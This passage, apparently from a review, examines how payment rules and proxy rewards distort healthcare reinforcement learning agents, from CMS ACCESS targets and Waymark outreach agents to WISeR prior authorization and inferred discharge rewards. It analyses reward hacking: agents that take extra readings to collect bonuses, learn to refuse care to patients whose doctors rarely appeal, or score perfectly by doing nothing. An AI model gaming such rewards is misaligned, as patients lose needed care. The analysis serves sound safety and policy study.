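Singh and colleagues tested the reward on simulated patients. Each week, the agent chose one of three medication levels and decided whether to arrange outreach, which made the patient more likely to take the medicine. It learned from the simulated decisions of three types of clinician. Half of the patients had clinicians who were slow to step up treatment, 30 percent had clinicians who did so faster, and 20 percent had faster clinicians who also used outreach often.

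One agent learned equally from all three types. A second gave more weight to clinicians whose patients did better. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), the same team's work on clinicians who override software, is the source of that idea. A third agent used the same weighting but a simpler reward of 2.5 points if the disease was under control at the end of the simulation and −2.5 points if the outcome was poor. The table shows the share of patients who reached each milestone.

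| Who chose the treatment | Blood pressure: improved | Blood pressure: controlled | Diabetes: improved | Diabetes: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clinicians | 96% | 14% | 91% | 27% |
| Agent with three bonuses, all clinicians equal | 85% | 14% | 72% | 16% |
| Agent with three bonuses, better clinicians favored | 89% | 12% | 74% | 17% |
| Agent with final-outcome reward, better clinicians favored | 97% | 18% | 92% | 42% |

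The agents trained on the three bonuses controlled diabetes less often than the clinicians they learned from. Switching to the final-outcome reward raised the agents' rate of diabetes control from 17 to 42 percent. Singh and colleagues nevertheless call the weighting of clinicians the "load-bearing innovation" and treat the choice of reward as secondary. With the three bonuses, the weighting raised the control rate by 1 percentage point for diabetes and lowered it by 2 for blood pressure. Singh and colleagues don't report results for an agent trained on the final-outcome reward with clinicians weighted equally, so the experiment can't show how much the weighting contributed to the best result.

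They suspect that the three bonuses rewarded partial progress too heavily, which left the agent little incentive to aim for full control. That could explain why so few patients reached control, but not why fewer of them reached even the first improvement. The cause may be the agent's description of a patient, which included how far the patient's reading had fallen but apparently not which bonuses the agent had already collected. The same action in the same state could then earn a bonus one week and nothing the next, which makes the action's value hard to learn. Adding a yes-or-no entry to the description for whether each bonus had been collected would test this explanation.

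The simulation also didn't test the roughly equal weights that supposedly came from CMS. Singh and colleagues instead used 1, 1.5 and 2.5 to separate the milestones clearly. They expect the three bonuses to do better with a more detailed description of each patient, and they may be right. For now, the main argument for the reward is its connection to CMS.

### What CMS's approval establishes

Singh and colleagues argue that the reward "inherits its validity from CMS itself". CMS's approval has some value because it means that organizations can collect the measures and auditors can check them, and CMS consulted clinical guidelines when it set the targets. The measures are also more closely connected to health than most claims data. Adding a diagnosis code doesn't lower a patient's blood pressure, and clinical trials have shown that lowering high blood pressure prevents strokes. Because improvement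 is measured from each patient's own starting point, organizations have less reason to avoid people who are far from control.

But approval doesn't establish that paying for these targets makes patients healthier. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, the program will evaluate whether the new payment method can improve health outcomes. In the first year, CMS randomly assigns one in ten eligible patients to a control group that can't join. The first patients won't complete their 12 months until July 2027, so CMS doesn't yet have the evidence needed to support a reward copied from these targets.

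The targets can also change for reasons unrelated to any patient. When CMS invited applications, it gave a 10 mmHg fall in blood pressure as an example target, but it later set the target at 15 mmHg. An agent would have earned a bonus for a 12 mmHg fall under the first target but earns nothing for the same fall under the second.

A contract also includes safeguards alongside its payment formula. CMS audits the readings, looks for signs of excessive treatment, and can remove an organization that overtreats its patients. This matters because driving blood pressure too low can make an older person dizzy and cause a fall. The reward copied from the contract includes the targets but not the safeguards, so a fall doesn't lower the agent's reward unless the designer includes it in ρ(a). Singh and colleagues propose a separate layer of software that sends risky decisions to a clinician. That should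 prevent some harm, but it can't correct the reward.

*Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (2023) suggests a better standard. In its model, a payer announces a reward, and a health care provider responds by choosing whom to treat. The reward is good if those choices produce outcomes close to the best achievable, and the shortfall is called regret. By this standard, a designer would have to show what an agent does when it maximizes the reward, regardless of who published the targets.

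### Measuring until a reading qualifies

The agent receives the improvement bonus at the first reading that qualifies, and it can schedule readings. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent should sometimes do so, since more frequent readings help it choose treatment. But more readings also give the agent more chances to receive the bonus because of an error in a reading.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure has really fallen by 5 mmHg and the target is a fall of 15. Assume that we know the starting pressure exactly, and that later readings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 10, as they might with stress, a missed pill or a badly fitted cuff. A reading then qualifies only if it is at least one standard deviation too low, which happens 16 percent of the time. With six independent readings, the chance that at least one qualifies is

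1 − 0.84⁶ ≈ 0.65

The chance of a bonus has risen from 16 to 65 percent, although the patient is no healthier. With a reading every week for a year, the agent is almost certain to receive the bonus.

Taking more readings can earn the agent more reward than treating the patient. In the simulation, the improvement bonus was worth 1 point, while an outreach action subtracted 0.005 points and a change of medicine subtracted 0.01. If scheduling a reading carries the same penalty as outreach, five extra readings raise the expected bonus by 0.49 points and subtract only 0.025. If a stronger medicine increased the true fall in blood pressure from 5 to 12 mmHg, the chance of a bonus with a single reading would rise from 16 to 38 percent, a gain of only 0.22 points. The agent could do both, but the more readings it takes, the less the medicine adds to this bonus. The bonus for blood pressure control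 still gives it some reason to treat.

The simulated agents couldn't exploit this, because they received a reading every week whatever they did. Even so, the results show how easy a first-reading bonus is to earn. Under the simulated clinicians, 96 percent of patients reached a fall of 15 mmHg at some point, but the average fall was only 13.8 mmHg. If all those patients had kept a fall of 15 or more, the average would have been at least 14.4, unless the others had become much worse. Many patients must therefore have qualified in an unusually good week.

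Most of this problem arose when Singh and colleagues turned the contract into a reward. CMS bases payment on a value from the end of the period, not on the first good reading. That value must be the average of at least three readings sent from the device rather than typed in. In the example, averaging three readings cuts the chance of a false success from 16 percent to about 4 percent.

The contract still leaves some room for gaming. An organization can submit its final value at any time from 90 days before the end of the 12 months until 60 days after. An early success still counts even if the patient's blood pressure rises again. An organization that took six separate averages and submitted the best would have about a 23 percent chance of a false success. CMS can ask for the device logs, which might expose this.

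The control bonus is harder to earn by luck because the simulation required four weekly readings in a row below 130 mmHg. A patient whose true pressure is 135 has a 31 percent chance of any one reading below 130, but less than a 1 percent chance of four in a row. Over a year of weekly readings, however, the chance of at least one such run is still about 27 percent.

A designer could instead base the improvement bonus on the average of all readings over a fixed period. In the original example, the average of six readings would show a fall of 15 mmHg only about 0.7 percent of the time, and more readings would make a false success rarer. The starting value needs to be an average too. If it is a single reading that was 10 mmHg too high, a true fall of 5 looks like a fall of 15, and the patient has an even chance of qualifying however many later readings the agent averages.

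## Spending and hospital use as the reward

Every insurer already has data on how much it spends on its members and how often they go to the hospital, while blood pressure readings take effort to collect. The designer of a decision agent can use either spending or hospital use as a proxy for health. Insurers also pay some contractors according to these numbers, so a reward built on them can closely match a contractor's income.

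### Cost as a label for need

The best-known failure of cost as a measure involved commercial prediction software, not a reinforcement learning agent. Health systems used the software's risk scores, which were based on the predicted cost of each patient's care, to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

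Obermeyer and colleagues compared the software's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients, and the software treated the lower cost as lower need. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

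A test of the software's accuracy would have missed the problem because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the software predicted costs equally well for both groups.

The software's maker confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and then worked with the researchers on a new label. The new label combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions and cut the bias by more than 80 percent on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence comes from one algorithm at one academic medical center, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

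Payment rules probably don't cause most of this error, because unequal access to care would distort costs under almost any of them. But cost is price times quantity, and payment rules set many of the prices. If Medicare doubled its fee for a hip replacement, everyone who had one would look needier. The new label has a different weakness, since heavy diagnosis coding can raise a patient's count of chronic conditions.

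Rewarding an agent for lowering cost can do more harm than predicting cost. Suppose an agent can have a nurse call one of two health plan members. Ms. C sees her doctor regularly, and a call would save $300 by lowering her chance of a $10,000 hospital stay by 3 percentage points. Mr. D has not seen a doctor in two years. A call would lead to $900 of overdue visits, tests and medicines, but would save $500 by lowering his chance of the same hospital stay by 5 points, so his spending would rise by $400 overall.

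The prediction software would fail to flag Mr. D because his care has cost so little. An agent rewarded for savings would go further and learn not to call people like him, since a call leads to overdue care that adds to spending. If the reward counted hospital stays instead of dollars, the overdue care would no longer lower the reward, and the agent would choose to call Mr. D.

### A reward for avoiding the hospital

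Waymark, the company behind the benefit ranking in Washington State, has built several agents with rewards that count hospital use. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 3,175 Medicaid members in Virginia and Washington State. At each decision, its agent recommends one of nine actions: support with chronic conditions, mental health or substance use; help with food, housing, transportation, utilities or childcare; or watchful waiting.

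The reward has several parts. The article's main text doesn't give their weights.

| Part of the reward | What it does |
|---|---|
| Acute events | Subtracts points for emergency visits and hospital stays; this is the main part |
| Risk score | Adds points in proportion to any fall in the member's calculated risk score |
| Prevention bonus | Adds points when no acute event follows, scaled by the member's risk beforehand |
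| Matching bonus | Adds points when the action fits the member's main area of risk |
| Safety penalties | Subtract points for actions that break clinical constraints; a separate filter also blocks unsuitable actions |

The risk-score part has the flaw described earlier, that a newly recorded illness counts against the agent. The prevention bonus can have the opposite effect. Suppose an acute event subtracts P points, and the bonus for avoiding one is b times the member's risk score ρ. The two parts together equal

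bρ − (P + bρ) × (1 if an acute event occurs, 0 if not)

The second term gives the agent more reason to prevent events in high-risk members, which is sensible. But the first term bases the reward on the risk score itself, whether or not the agent's action helped. If the software recalculates risk at each decision, a new diagnosis recorded by a nurse raises the score, which lowers the agent's reward once but then increases the bonus at every later decision without an acute event. The weights determine which effect is larger.

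The agent learned by a method called SARSA, for state-action-reward-state-action. The method described in the first section updates an action's value using the best action available next. SARSA uses the action that staff actually took next:

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

SARSA estimates an action's value on the assumption that staff will keep working as they did before. Basu and colleagues chose it partly because they expected it to keep recommendations close to existing practice.

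They tested the agent on 318 members whose records they had held out of training. No member received care on the agent's advice, so the results are estimates from a neural network trained to predict how a member's condition changes after each action. The estimated rate of acute events was 46 percent with the agent and 58 percent with the staff's own choices, a difference of 12 points (95 percent confidence interval, 2.2 to 21.8 points).

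That interval reflects the sample of members more than the quality of the predictions. The network's predicted probabilities differed from observed rates by about 8 percentage points on average, an error two-thirds as large as the estimated benefit. Some of that error would cancel if it affected both estimates equally, but the agent often recommended actions that staff had rarely taken, and the network had little data on those.

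Basu and colleagues also used a doubly robust estimate, which combines a model of outcomes with a model of how staff choose actions and works if either model is right. It gave a similar reduction of 11.2 points. They infer from this that unmeasured differences between members probably didn't bias the result much, but that doesn't follow. If staff offered housing help mostly to members in crisis and the crisis wasn't recorded, neither model would account for it. They call for a randomized trial, which would solve this problem.

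### Less help with mental health, housing and food

The agent's recommendations differed greatly from what staff had done. The last column shows how many members had a related condition or need on record.

| Recommendation | Staff | Agent | Members with a related need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic-condition support | 36% | 54% | 43% (high blood pressure) |
| Substance use support | Under 0.1% | 26% | 20% |
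| Mental health support | 34% | 4% | 38% (depression) |
| Housing help | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| Food help | 9% | 1% | 23% |

One possible explanation is that the Waymark program Sheth and colleagues studied earns its income through shared savings when emergency visits and hospital stays fall, and the agent's reward counts the same events. Help with a housing application may take months to lead to a home, and much of the benefit, such as a child staying in the same school, never appears in hospital records. Such help would therefore add little to the agent's reward or, under a shared-savings contract, to the company's income.

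Basu and colleagues offer a clinical explanation for the shift, writing that it reflects learned patterns "rather than a devaluation of mental health interventions." Their reviewers read 200 cases in which the agent and staff disagreed. Where staff had chosen mental health support and the agent chose substance use support, the reviewers often found that substance use was contributing to the member's anxiety or depression.

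This explanation is plausible for some members, but it can't account for the whole shift. Even if every member with a recorded substance use disorder also had depression, at least 18 percent of members would have depression without a recorded substance use disorder, yet the agent recommended mental health support only 4 percent of the time. The explanation also doesn't cover housing and food.

The reviewers credited the agent with identifying cases in which poor housing worsened a lung disease or a member with diabetes lacked food. According to the article, cases that combined medical and social needs accounted for 65 percent of the estimated benefit, and among the members who gained most, the agent prevented one acute event for every 4.2 people. If both figures describe the same group, it includes about a third of all members. Yet only 4 percent of recommendations were for housing or food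 help, so the agent must usually have recommended something else for these members, probably support with their chronic conditions. That might be the best way to keep them out of the hospital, but it wouldn't solve their housing or food problems.

A third explanation is a shortage of data. Staff chose substance use support less than once in a thousand decisions, so the agent had almost no evidence about its effects. As in the sepsis records, an option that hardly anyone has tried can look best because nothing has yet gone wrong with it. The same shortage affects the network that estimated the 12-point benefit. This explanation for the jump from under 0.1 to 26 percent seems at least as likely as the other two.

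Retraining the agent on the same records with a different reward would test part of this. If the designer rewarded better housing or lower scores on a depression questionnaire, and the agent still rarely recommended housing help or mental health support, the hospital-based reward would not be the main cause. Removing the risk-score part and the two bonuses from the original reward, one at a time, would show how much each contributed.

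The missing evidence on substance use support would have to come from a trial, because retraining can't supply it. Researchers could randomly offer substance use support or mental health support to members with both depression and signs of substance use, then track their symptoms and hospital visits. If substance use support improved both, the result would favor the clinical explanation. If it reduced visits but left members more depressed than mental health support did, the reward would be steering the agent away from what those members need.

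Even that result wouldn't prove that the payment rule caused the error. Other researchers also judge outreach programs by acute visits, so Waymark might have chosen the same reward even if health plans paid it a flat fee. A better test would compare rewards chosen by companies that do similar work under different contracts.

### When no bad news is the best score

*Test-Time Learning and Inference-Time Deliberation for Efficiency-First Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by researchers at Waymark, uses a simpler reward. The data contain 2.77 million logged steps from about 168,000 members, with actions such as a text, a phone call, a video call or an in-person visit. A step scores zero, the maximum, unless an unplanned emergency visit or hospital stay follows. Basu and colleagues used the same kind of reward in their work on weekly outreach and call it a "conservative proxy".

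In *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*, which uses the same data, only 1.82 percent of steps led to an adverse event. The other 98 percent got the maximum score, including any in which a sick member couldn't get to a hospital.

Black members averaged −0.150 per episode and White members −0.177, so Black members did better by this reward. They may have been healthier, or the program may have followed them for less time, but they may also have had more trouble getting care. Given the findings on cost and race, a designer shouldn't assume that fewer hospital visits mean better health.

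The reward also penalizes visits that a member needs. If a nurse tells someone with chest pain to go to the emergency room, the agent receives the same penalty as for a visit that a working phone line at the clinic could have prevented. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (Patel, Baum and Basu, 2024) predicted non-emergency visits separately from acute visits of all kinds, so a designer could penalize only avoidable visits.

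When the agent makes a recommendation, the software adjusts the value of each action:

score = estimated return − β × uncertainty − λ × risk of harm − λ_cost × staff cost

Staff cost is the time an action takes multiplied by the worker's wage, plus travel. It is worth including because a worker who is driving to one member can't help another. A manager can raise or lower λ_cost without retraining the agent.

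It also makes the score resemble the profit of a company whose income comes from shared savings. Such a company earns money when hospital visits fall and spends money on staff. Suppose it keeps $1,000 for each visit it prevents, and one unit of staff cost is $5. If a visit subtracts one point and the other two penalties are zero, the agent maximizes the company's profit when λ_cost is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. These dollar figures are invented, but the one-point penalty fits the published totals of about 50,000 adverse events and a return of about −50,000.

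The researchers tried much higher settings.

| Staff-cost penalty (λ_cost) | Expected staff cost | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | −0.131 |
| 0.25 | 1.18 | −0.147 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | −0.151 |
| 1 | 1.01 | −0.153 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.153 |

With λ_cost at 0.25, an action that costs 17 units loses 4 points more than one that costs 1 unit, and that difference equals the penalty for four emergency visits. The agent therefore almost always chooses the cheapest kinds of outreach. By these estimates, the program would cut staff cost by 93 percent and have about 12 percent more adverse events. The table has no results for values between 0 and 0.25, where a manager would face a realistic choice between staff time and members' health.

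In a separate comparison, a policy that always took the cheapest action scored −0.173, the worst of seven policies, while imitating staff scored −0.165. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that the reward simply favors cheap outreach, because the policy in the last row of the table also takes the cheapest actions and scored −0.153. These two estimates of nearly the same policy differ by 0.020, more than twice the 0.008 gap between always taking the cheapest action and imitating staff.

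Waymark's method scored a perfect −0.000 in that comparison, which the researchers interpret as a prediction that it would avoid the harms counted in their reward. No outreach program could prevent every emergency visit among 168,000 people. The same table lists a score of −0.131 for the method without its staff-cost penalty. The perfect score also came with an expected staff cost of only 0.05 units, although the cheapest outreach costs about 1. Perhaps the safety filter blocked every action in most situations, and the evaluation treated doing nothing as having zero cost and zero harm. Whatever the cause, the perfect score shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method works.

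### Paying vendors for averted spending

Medicare now has a program in which a company's income depends on avoided spending. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and may run through 2031. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. A private technology company in each state reviews the requests and claims.

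CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) mentions AI and machine learning but not reinforcement learning, so WISeR is evidence about the payment rule and how companies respond to it, not about what a trained agent does.

For a refused request, CMS pays the company

benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically pays for the service in that area. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 percent. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for a nerve stimulator service in 2024. With that figure as the benchmark and an assumed discount of 10 percent, the company earns nothing for an approval, but a refusal earns it $3,870 at full quality and $3,483 at the lowest quality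 level.

CMS has tried to keep companies from refusing too many requests. A clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company loses its payment for a refusal if it approves the request within 120 days or if a later appeal succeeds. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company gets at most one payment per patient for a given service and bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, which gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS also audits decisions and can expel a company.

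The quality multiplier can deter wrongful refusals until it reaches its 90 percent floor, after which only the other safeguards discourage more of them. Suppose a company correctly refuses 1,000 requests, and adding some wrongful refusals lowers its multiplier from 100 to 95 percent. If all the requests are equally priced, the wrongful refusals lose it money unless at least 53 of them stand, since 1,053 × 0.95 is just over 1,000.

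Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota found a quick and significant drop in use of the targeted services, according to *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026). *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that in the first six months, steroid injections fell by about 15 percent relative to other states and other targeted services by about 20 percent, while untargeted services didn't change significantly. The data include patients outside Medicare, so the effect on the patients WISeR covers may be larger.

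The drop doesn't show how much of the missing care was wasteful, and some of it may only have been delayed. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that, in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Some doctors may also have stopped requesting these services. That would save Medicare money but earn the company nothing, because CMS pays for refusals, not for requests that were never made.

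Between January and March, CMS sent warnings to four of the six companies. It told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. It told the Washington company that its "denial patterns" raised questions. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed most of their trouble on technical problems and a rushed start. As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) found reports of patient harm in about 1,000 pages of other CMS records. Cohen's organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued for those records and opposes much government use of automated decisions.

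Delays and missing letters could happen under any payment rule, so they are weak evidence about whether paying for refusals causes wrongful ones. Medicare's regular claims contractors are a useful comparison because CMS covers the cost of their reviews whatever they decide. If both kinds of reviewer judged the same requests under the same coverage rules, and the WISeR companies refused more of those that independent doctors considered justified, payment would be a likely cause. None of the 2026 results includes such a test. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, but the spending law that keeps the program running expires on December 11, so Congress may not leave much time for a test.

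If a company did train an agent on this payment, the agent could learn which doctors give up. Suppose two patients have equally good reasons for a nerve stimulator, but one patient's doctor has billing staff who get 90 percent of refusals reversed, while the other's works in a small practice that gets 20 percent reversed. Before review costs, refusing the first request earns the company $387 on average, and refusing the second earns $3,096. The second refusal would also look more accurate in the records, because an unreversed refusal looks the same as a correct one.

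## Rewards inferred from clinicians' decisions

A designer who doesn't trust claims or contracts to define good care might instead infer rewards from clinicians' decisions. Experienced doctors and nurses weigh things that nobody has put into a formula, and medical records contain thousands of their decisions. But clinicians also work under payment rules. If those rules affect their decisions, an agent that learns from the decisions can pick up the influence of payment even when the data contain no prices.

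### Turning choices into a reward

The simplest approach is to imitate clinicians. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) does this by estimating the probability that clinicians choose each treatment for a patient in a given state. An agent can then recommend the most common choice without any reward. A more selective version copies only the best clinicians. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) argues that such software should concentrate on decisions where experts and non-experts choose differently. If payment rules have given both groups the same habit, the software will treat that habit as routine.

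Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that clinicians are trying to maximize some reward, and searches for the one under which their decisions look best or nearly best. An agent can then maximize that reward in situations the clinicians never faced. In preference learning, someone judges one course of treatment better than another, and the software gives the better one a higher reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that preference learning allows learning from imperfect records.

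Economists have estimated rewards from behavior since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at much the same mathematics. In its simplest form, for two actions a and b in state s,

ln [P(a | s) ÷ P(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

P is the probability that the clinician chooses an action, and Q is again the action's value. If surgeons operate on 80 percent of patients with some condition and prescribe medicine to the other 20 percent, the formula gives surgery a value ln 4, or about 1.4 units, higher than medicine. If they operate partly because surgery pays well, part of that difference reflects the fee.

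Many rewards fit the same behavior. Adding a potential-based term to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as explained in an earlier section, so the designer can't tell from behavior whether the reward contains one. Rawat and Rust also describe a reward that always fits perfectly, which gives each action the logarithm of how often clinicians chose it. An agent that maximizes this reward copies the clinicians, even after circumstances change. To choose among the rewards that fit, the designer has to add an assumption, such as a known reward for one action in every state. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too, even though it fits the data.

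Inferred rewards can also be wrong when records omit information that clinicians used. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors give Treatment A to the 25 percent of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If blood pressure is missing from the records, standard methods may make B look better and the doctors look wrong a quarter of the time.

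The missing fact could also be how much the doctor is paid. Suppose a quarter of patients have insurance that pays doctors much more for A, and doctors choose A for those patients. The records would look the same as in the blood pressure example. Benac and colleagues' method estimates how much information must be missing for the doctors' choices to look optimal, but it can't identify that information. A designer who trusted the doctors' expertise would probably mistake a difference in fees for a difference in health. Adding the insurer to the data wouldn't be enough, because the agent would learn that A suits people with that insurance.

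### Fees and the amount of care

Medicare adjusts doctors' fees for local costs such as rent and wages. In 1997 it merged 210 payment areas into 89, which raised fees in some counties and lowered them in others. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) used the merger to separate the effect of fees from that of other local changes. On average, a 2 percent rise in fees led to 3 percent more care, although the response took several years. Fees had a much larger effect on elective procedures such as cataract surgery than on dialysis or cancer procedures.

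An agent that imitated doctors in a county where fees had risen would therefore recommend more cataract surgery than one trained where fees had fallen. The extra care isn't necessarily wasteful. Among patients with heart disease, Clemens and Gottlieb found no significant effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out benefit or harm. Elective care responds strongly to fees, which is a problem for designers because clinicians' judgment matters most in elective decisions.

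Fees also differ between insurers. Coey (2015), in *Physicians' financial incentives and treatment choices in heart attack management*, found that invasive treatments are more common under private plans that pay doctors more for them, even after adjusting for diagnosis and provider.

### The best day to send a patient home

Long-term care hospitals treat people who need weeks of hospital care after a serious illness, such as patients who depend on a ventilator. From 2007 to 2012, Medicare paid these hospitals about $1,380 a day until the stay reached a threshold that depended on the diagnosis. The payment then jumped by about $13,600, and Medicare paid nothing more for further days, according to *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018). The share of patients discharged each day rose from about 2 percent before the threshold to 9 percent on the day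 they reached it.

The jump was larger for ventilator patients. Eliason, Grieco and colleagues (2017) report in *Strategic Patient Discharge* that the average payment rose from $47,538 on the day before the threshold to $78,530 once the patient reached it. The hospitals discharged 25.7 percent of patients in the three days after the threshold and 6.8 percent in the three days before it.

The timing of patients' recovery probably doesn't explain the spike in discharges, even though Medicare based the threshold on typical stays. The spike for ventilator patients moved with the threshold, from day 30 in 2004 to day 27 in 2013, and there was no spike in 2002, before the lump sum existed. Deaths, which hospitals can't schedule, didn't rise on the threshold day. For-profit hospitals discharged 9.2 times as many patients on the threshold day as on the day before, and nonprofit hospitals 4.6 times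 as many.

Nobody appears to have trained an agent on these discharges, but we can estimate what it would learn. In 2013, hospitals discharged 1.4 percent of ventilator patients on day 26 and 10.2 percent on day 27. If 87 percent were still in the hospital at the threshold, the average for 2004 to 2013, a remaining patient's odds of discharge rose about eightfold between those two days. By the formula above, the inferred value of sending the patient home, relative to another day in the hospital, rose by about 2.1 units.

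Because the data contain no payments, the software has to explain that rise in some other way, and a reward for completing 27 days of treatment would fit well. An agent that maximized this reward would keep a patient who was ready to leave on day 20 for another week. The same software would find a reward for completing 30 days in the 2004 records, and no reward tied to a particular day in the 2002 records. The three-day difference between the 2004 and 2013 rewards is payment-driven error in the strict sense, because it follows the payment rule.

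The error would also be hard to recognize because the thresholds ranged from 14 to 56 days depending on the diagnosis. The agent would learn a different best day for each disease, as a good doctor might.

Checking patients' outcomes could mislead a designer further. Einav and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days of discharge fell sharply at the threshold. This was probably because hospitals delayed discharging healthier patients until then, while many of those who left earlier went to an ordinary hospital or a hospice because they were very sick. A designer who saw only the drop in deaths might conclude that patients do better if they stay until the threshold. When the researchers counted deaths from the day of admission, wherever the patient was, they found no change at the threshold.

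The longer stays may not have caused more deaths, but the study couldn't rule out other harms, such as infections. Eliason and colleagues estimate that without the threshold, patients would have left about a week earlier on average. They also cite a press report about a Kansas hospital where a case manager refused to discharge a patient even though the doctor and the family wanted the patient to leave. The hospital had calculated that it would lose $3,853.52. In the records, that patient's discharge date would look like a clinical decision.

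### Learning from rejected advice

Clinicians reject much of the advice that software gives them, overriding between 46 and 96 percent of medication alerts in studies. *Learning from Disagreement*, by Singh and colleagues, treats each override as a comparison in which the clinician preferred another action a′ to the recommendation r.

The main example is a 67-year-old patient with heart failure. The software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital stays for heart failure by about 26 percent. The primary care clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. Under fee-for-service, the referral brings billable visits and nobody pays a penalty for the delay. Under a contract that pays for results, the delay hurts the organization financially. A clinician who has never started anyone on the drug may also refer the patient for that reason.

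Singh and colleagues therefore include both the contract and the clinician's skill in their formula:

P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)])

Here c is the contract, and κ (kappa) is the clinician's estimated capability for that kind of decision, from 0 to 1. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The weight β(κ) equals β₀ + β₁κ, where both constants are positive, so the software learns more from capable clinicians. If β₀ = 1, β₁ = 4, and a′ is really better by half a point, a clinician with a capability of 0.2 prefers a′ 71 percent of the time, and one with a capability of 0.9 prefers it 91 percent of the time.

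The reward R(s, a, c) can give the same treatment different values under different contracts. Singh and colleagues write that the right action "incorporates both clinical value and economic context", but they also want the software to learn which action is clinically correct for the patient. These aims conflict in a fee-for-service clinic, where the referral may have the higher reward and software that used the clinic's contract would then recommend it. The designer could avoid this by entering a results-based contract for every clinic, but only if that contract leads to the right treatment.

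### How good advice can disappear

The capability weight is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*, in which software stops giving correct advice because many clinicians lack the skill to follow it. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians have little experience with heart failure drugs and override the software's recommendation, while the other 15 accept it. Software that gives all 50 clinicians equal weight learns that referral is better.

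Whether the weights fix this depends on their size, which the article does not specify. Suppose the 35 have a capability of 0.2 and the 15 have 0.9, and each decision counts in proportion to β(κ). With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 4, the overrides count for 63 and the acceptances for 69, so the software keeps the drug. With β₁ = 2, they count for 49 and 42, so it drops the drug. In this example, the software keeps the drug only if β₁ is at least about three times β₀.

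Inexperience pushes clinicians toward referral, much as a fee would, but the formula also wrongly treats it as random error. Because β is always positive, even the least capable clinician should, under the formula, choose the better action more than half the time. In the example, nearly all of the inexperienced clinicians choose the worse one.

Estimating capability is also difficult because the software rates clinicians by how well its current reward predicts their decisions, then uses the ratings to update the reward. In a long-term care hospital, a doctor who sent patients home on day 20 would be hard to predict and would get a low rating. Singh and colleagues warn that if capable clinicians share a bias, the weighting will amplify it. They propose rejecting any reward whose preferred actions are associated with worse outcomes, but add that this check requires careful causal methods. A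 simple comparison of outcomes, for example, would have supported the wrong discharge day because of the fall in deaths after discharge.

Singh and colleagues describe another failure that the weighting can't prevent. If an organization has trained its clinicians to refer few patients to cardiologists, the clinicians override referral advice, and the software learns to give it less often. Some patients who need a cardiologist never see one, and when their condition worsens, nothing in the data links this to the missing referral. Clinicians can't accept or reject advice they never receive, so the software gets no further evidence that it was wrong. Meanwhile, overrides become rare and the capability estimates stabilize, which makes the system look successful.

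To catch this, Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally testing low-ranked recommendations, comparing the advice with clinical guidelines, and tracking what the software has stopped recommending. Guidelines would help more with the heart failure drug than with a discharge date, for which there may be no precise standard.

The article reports no empirical validation of the formula, the weights or the safeguards. The ideas came from a live deployment run by Altitude, the authors' employer. The authors say that validation is under way. The clinician counts and capability scores in the examples are illustrative.

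### Better contracts or better adjustment?

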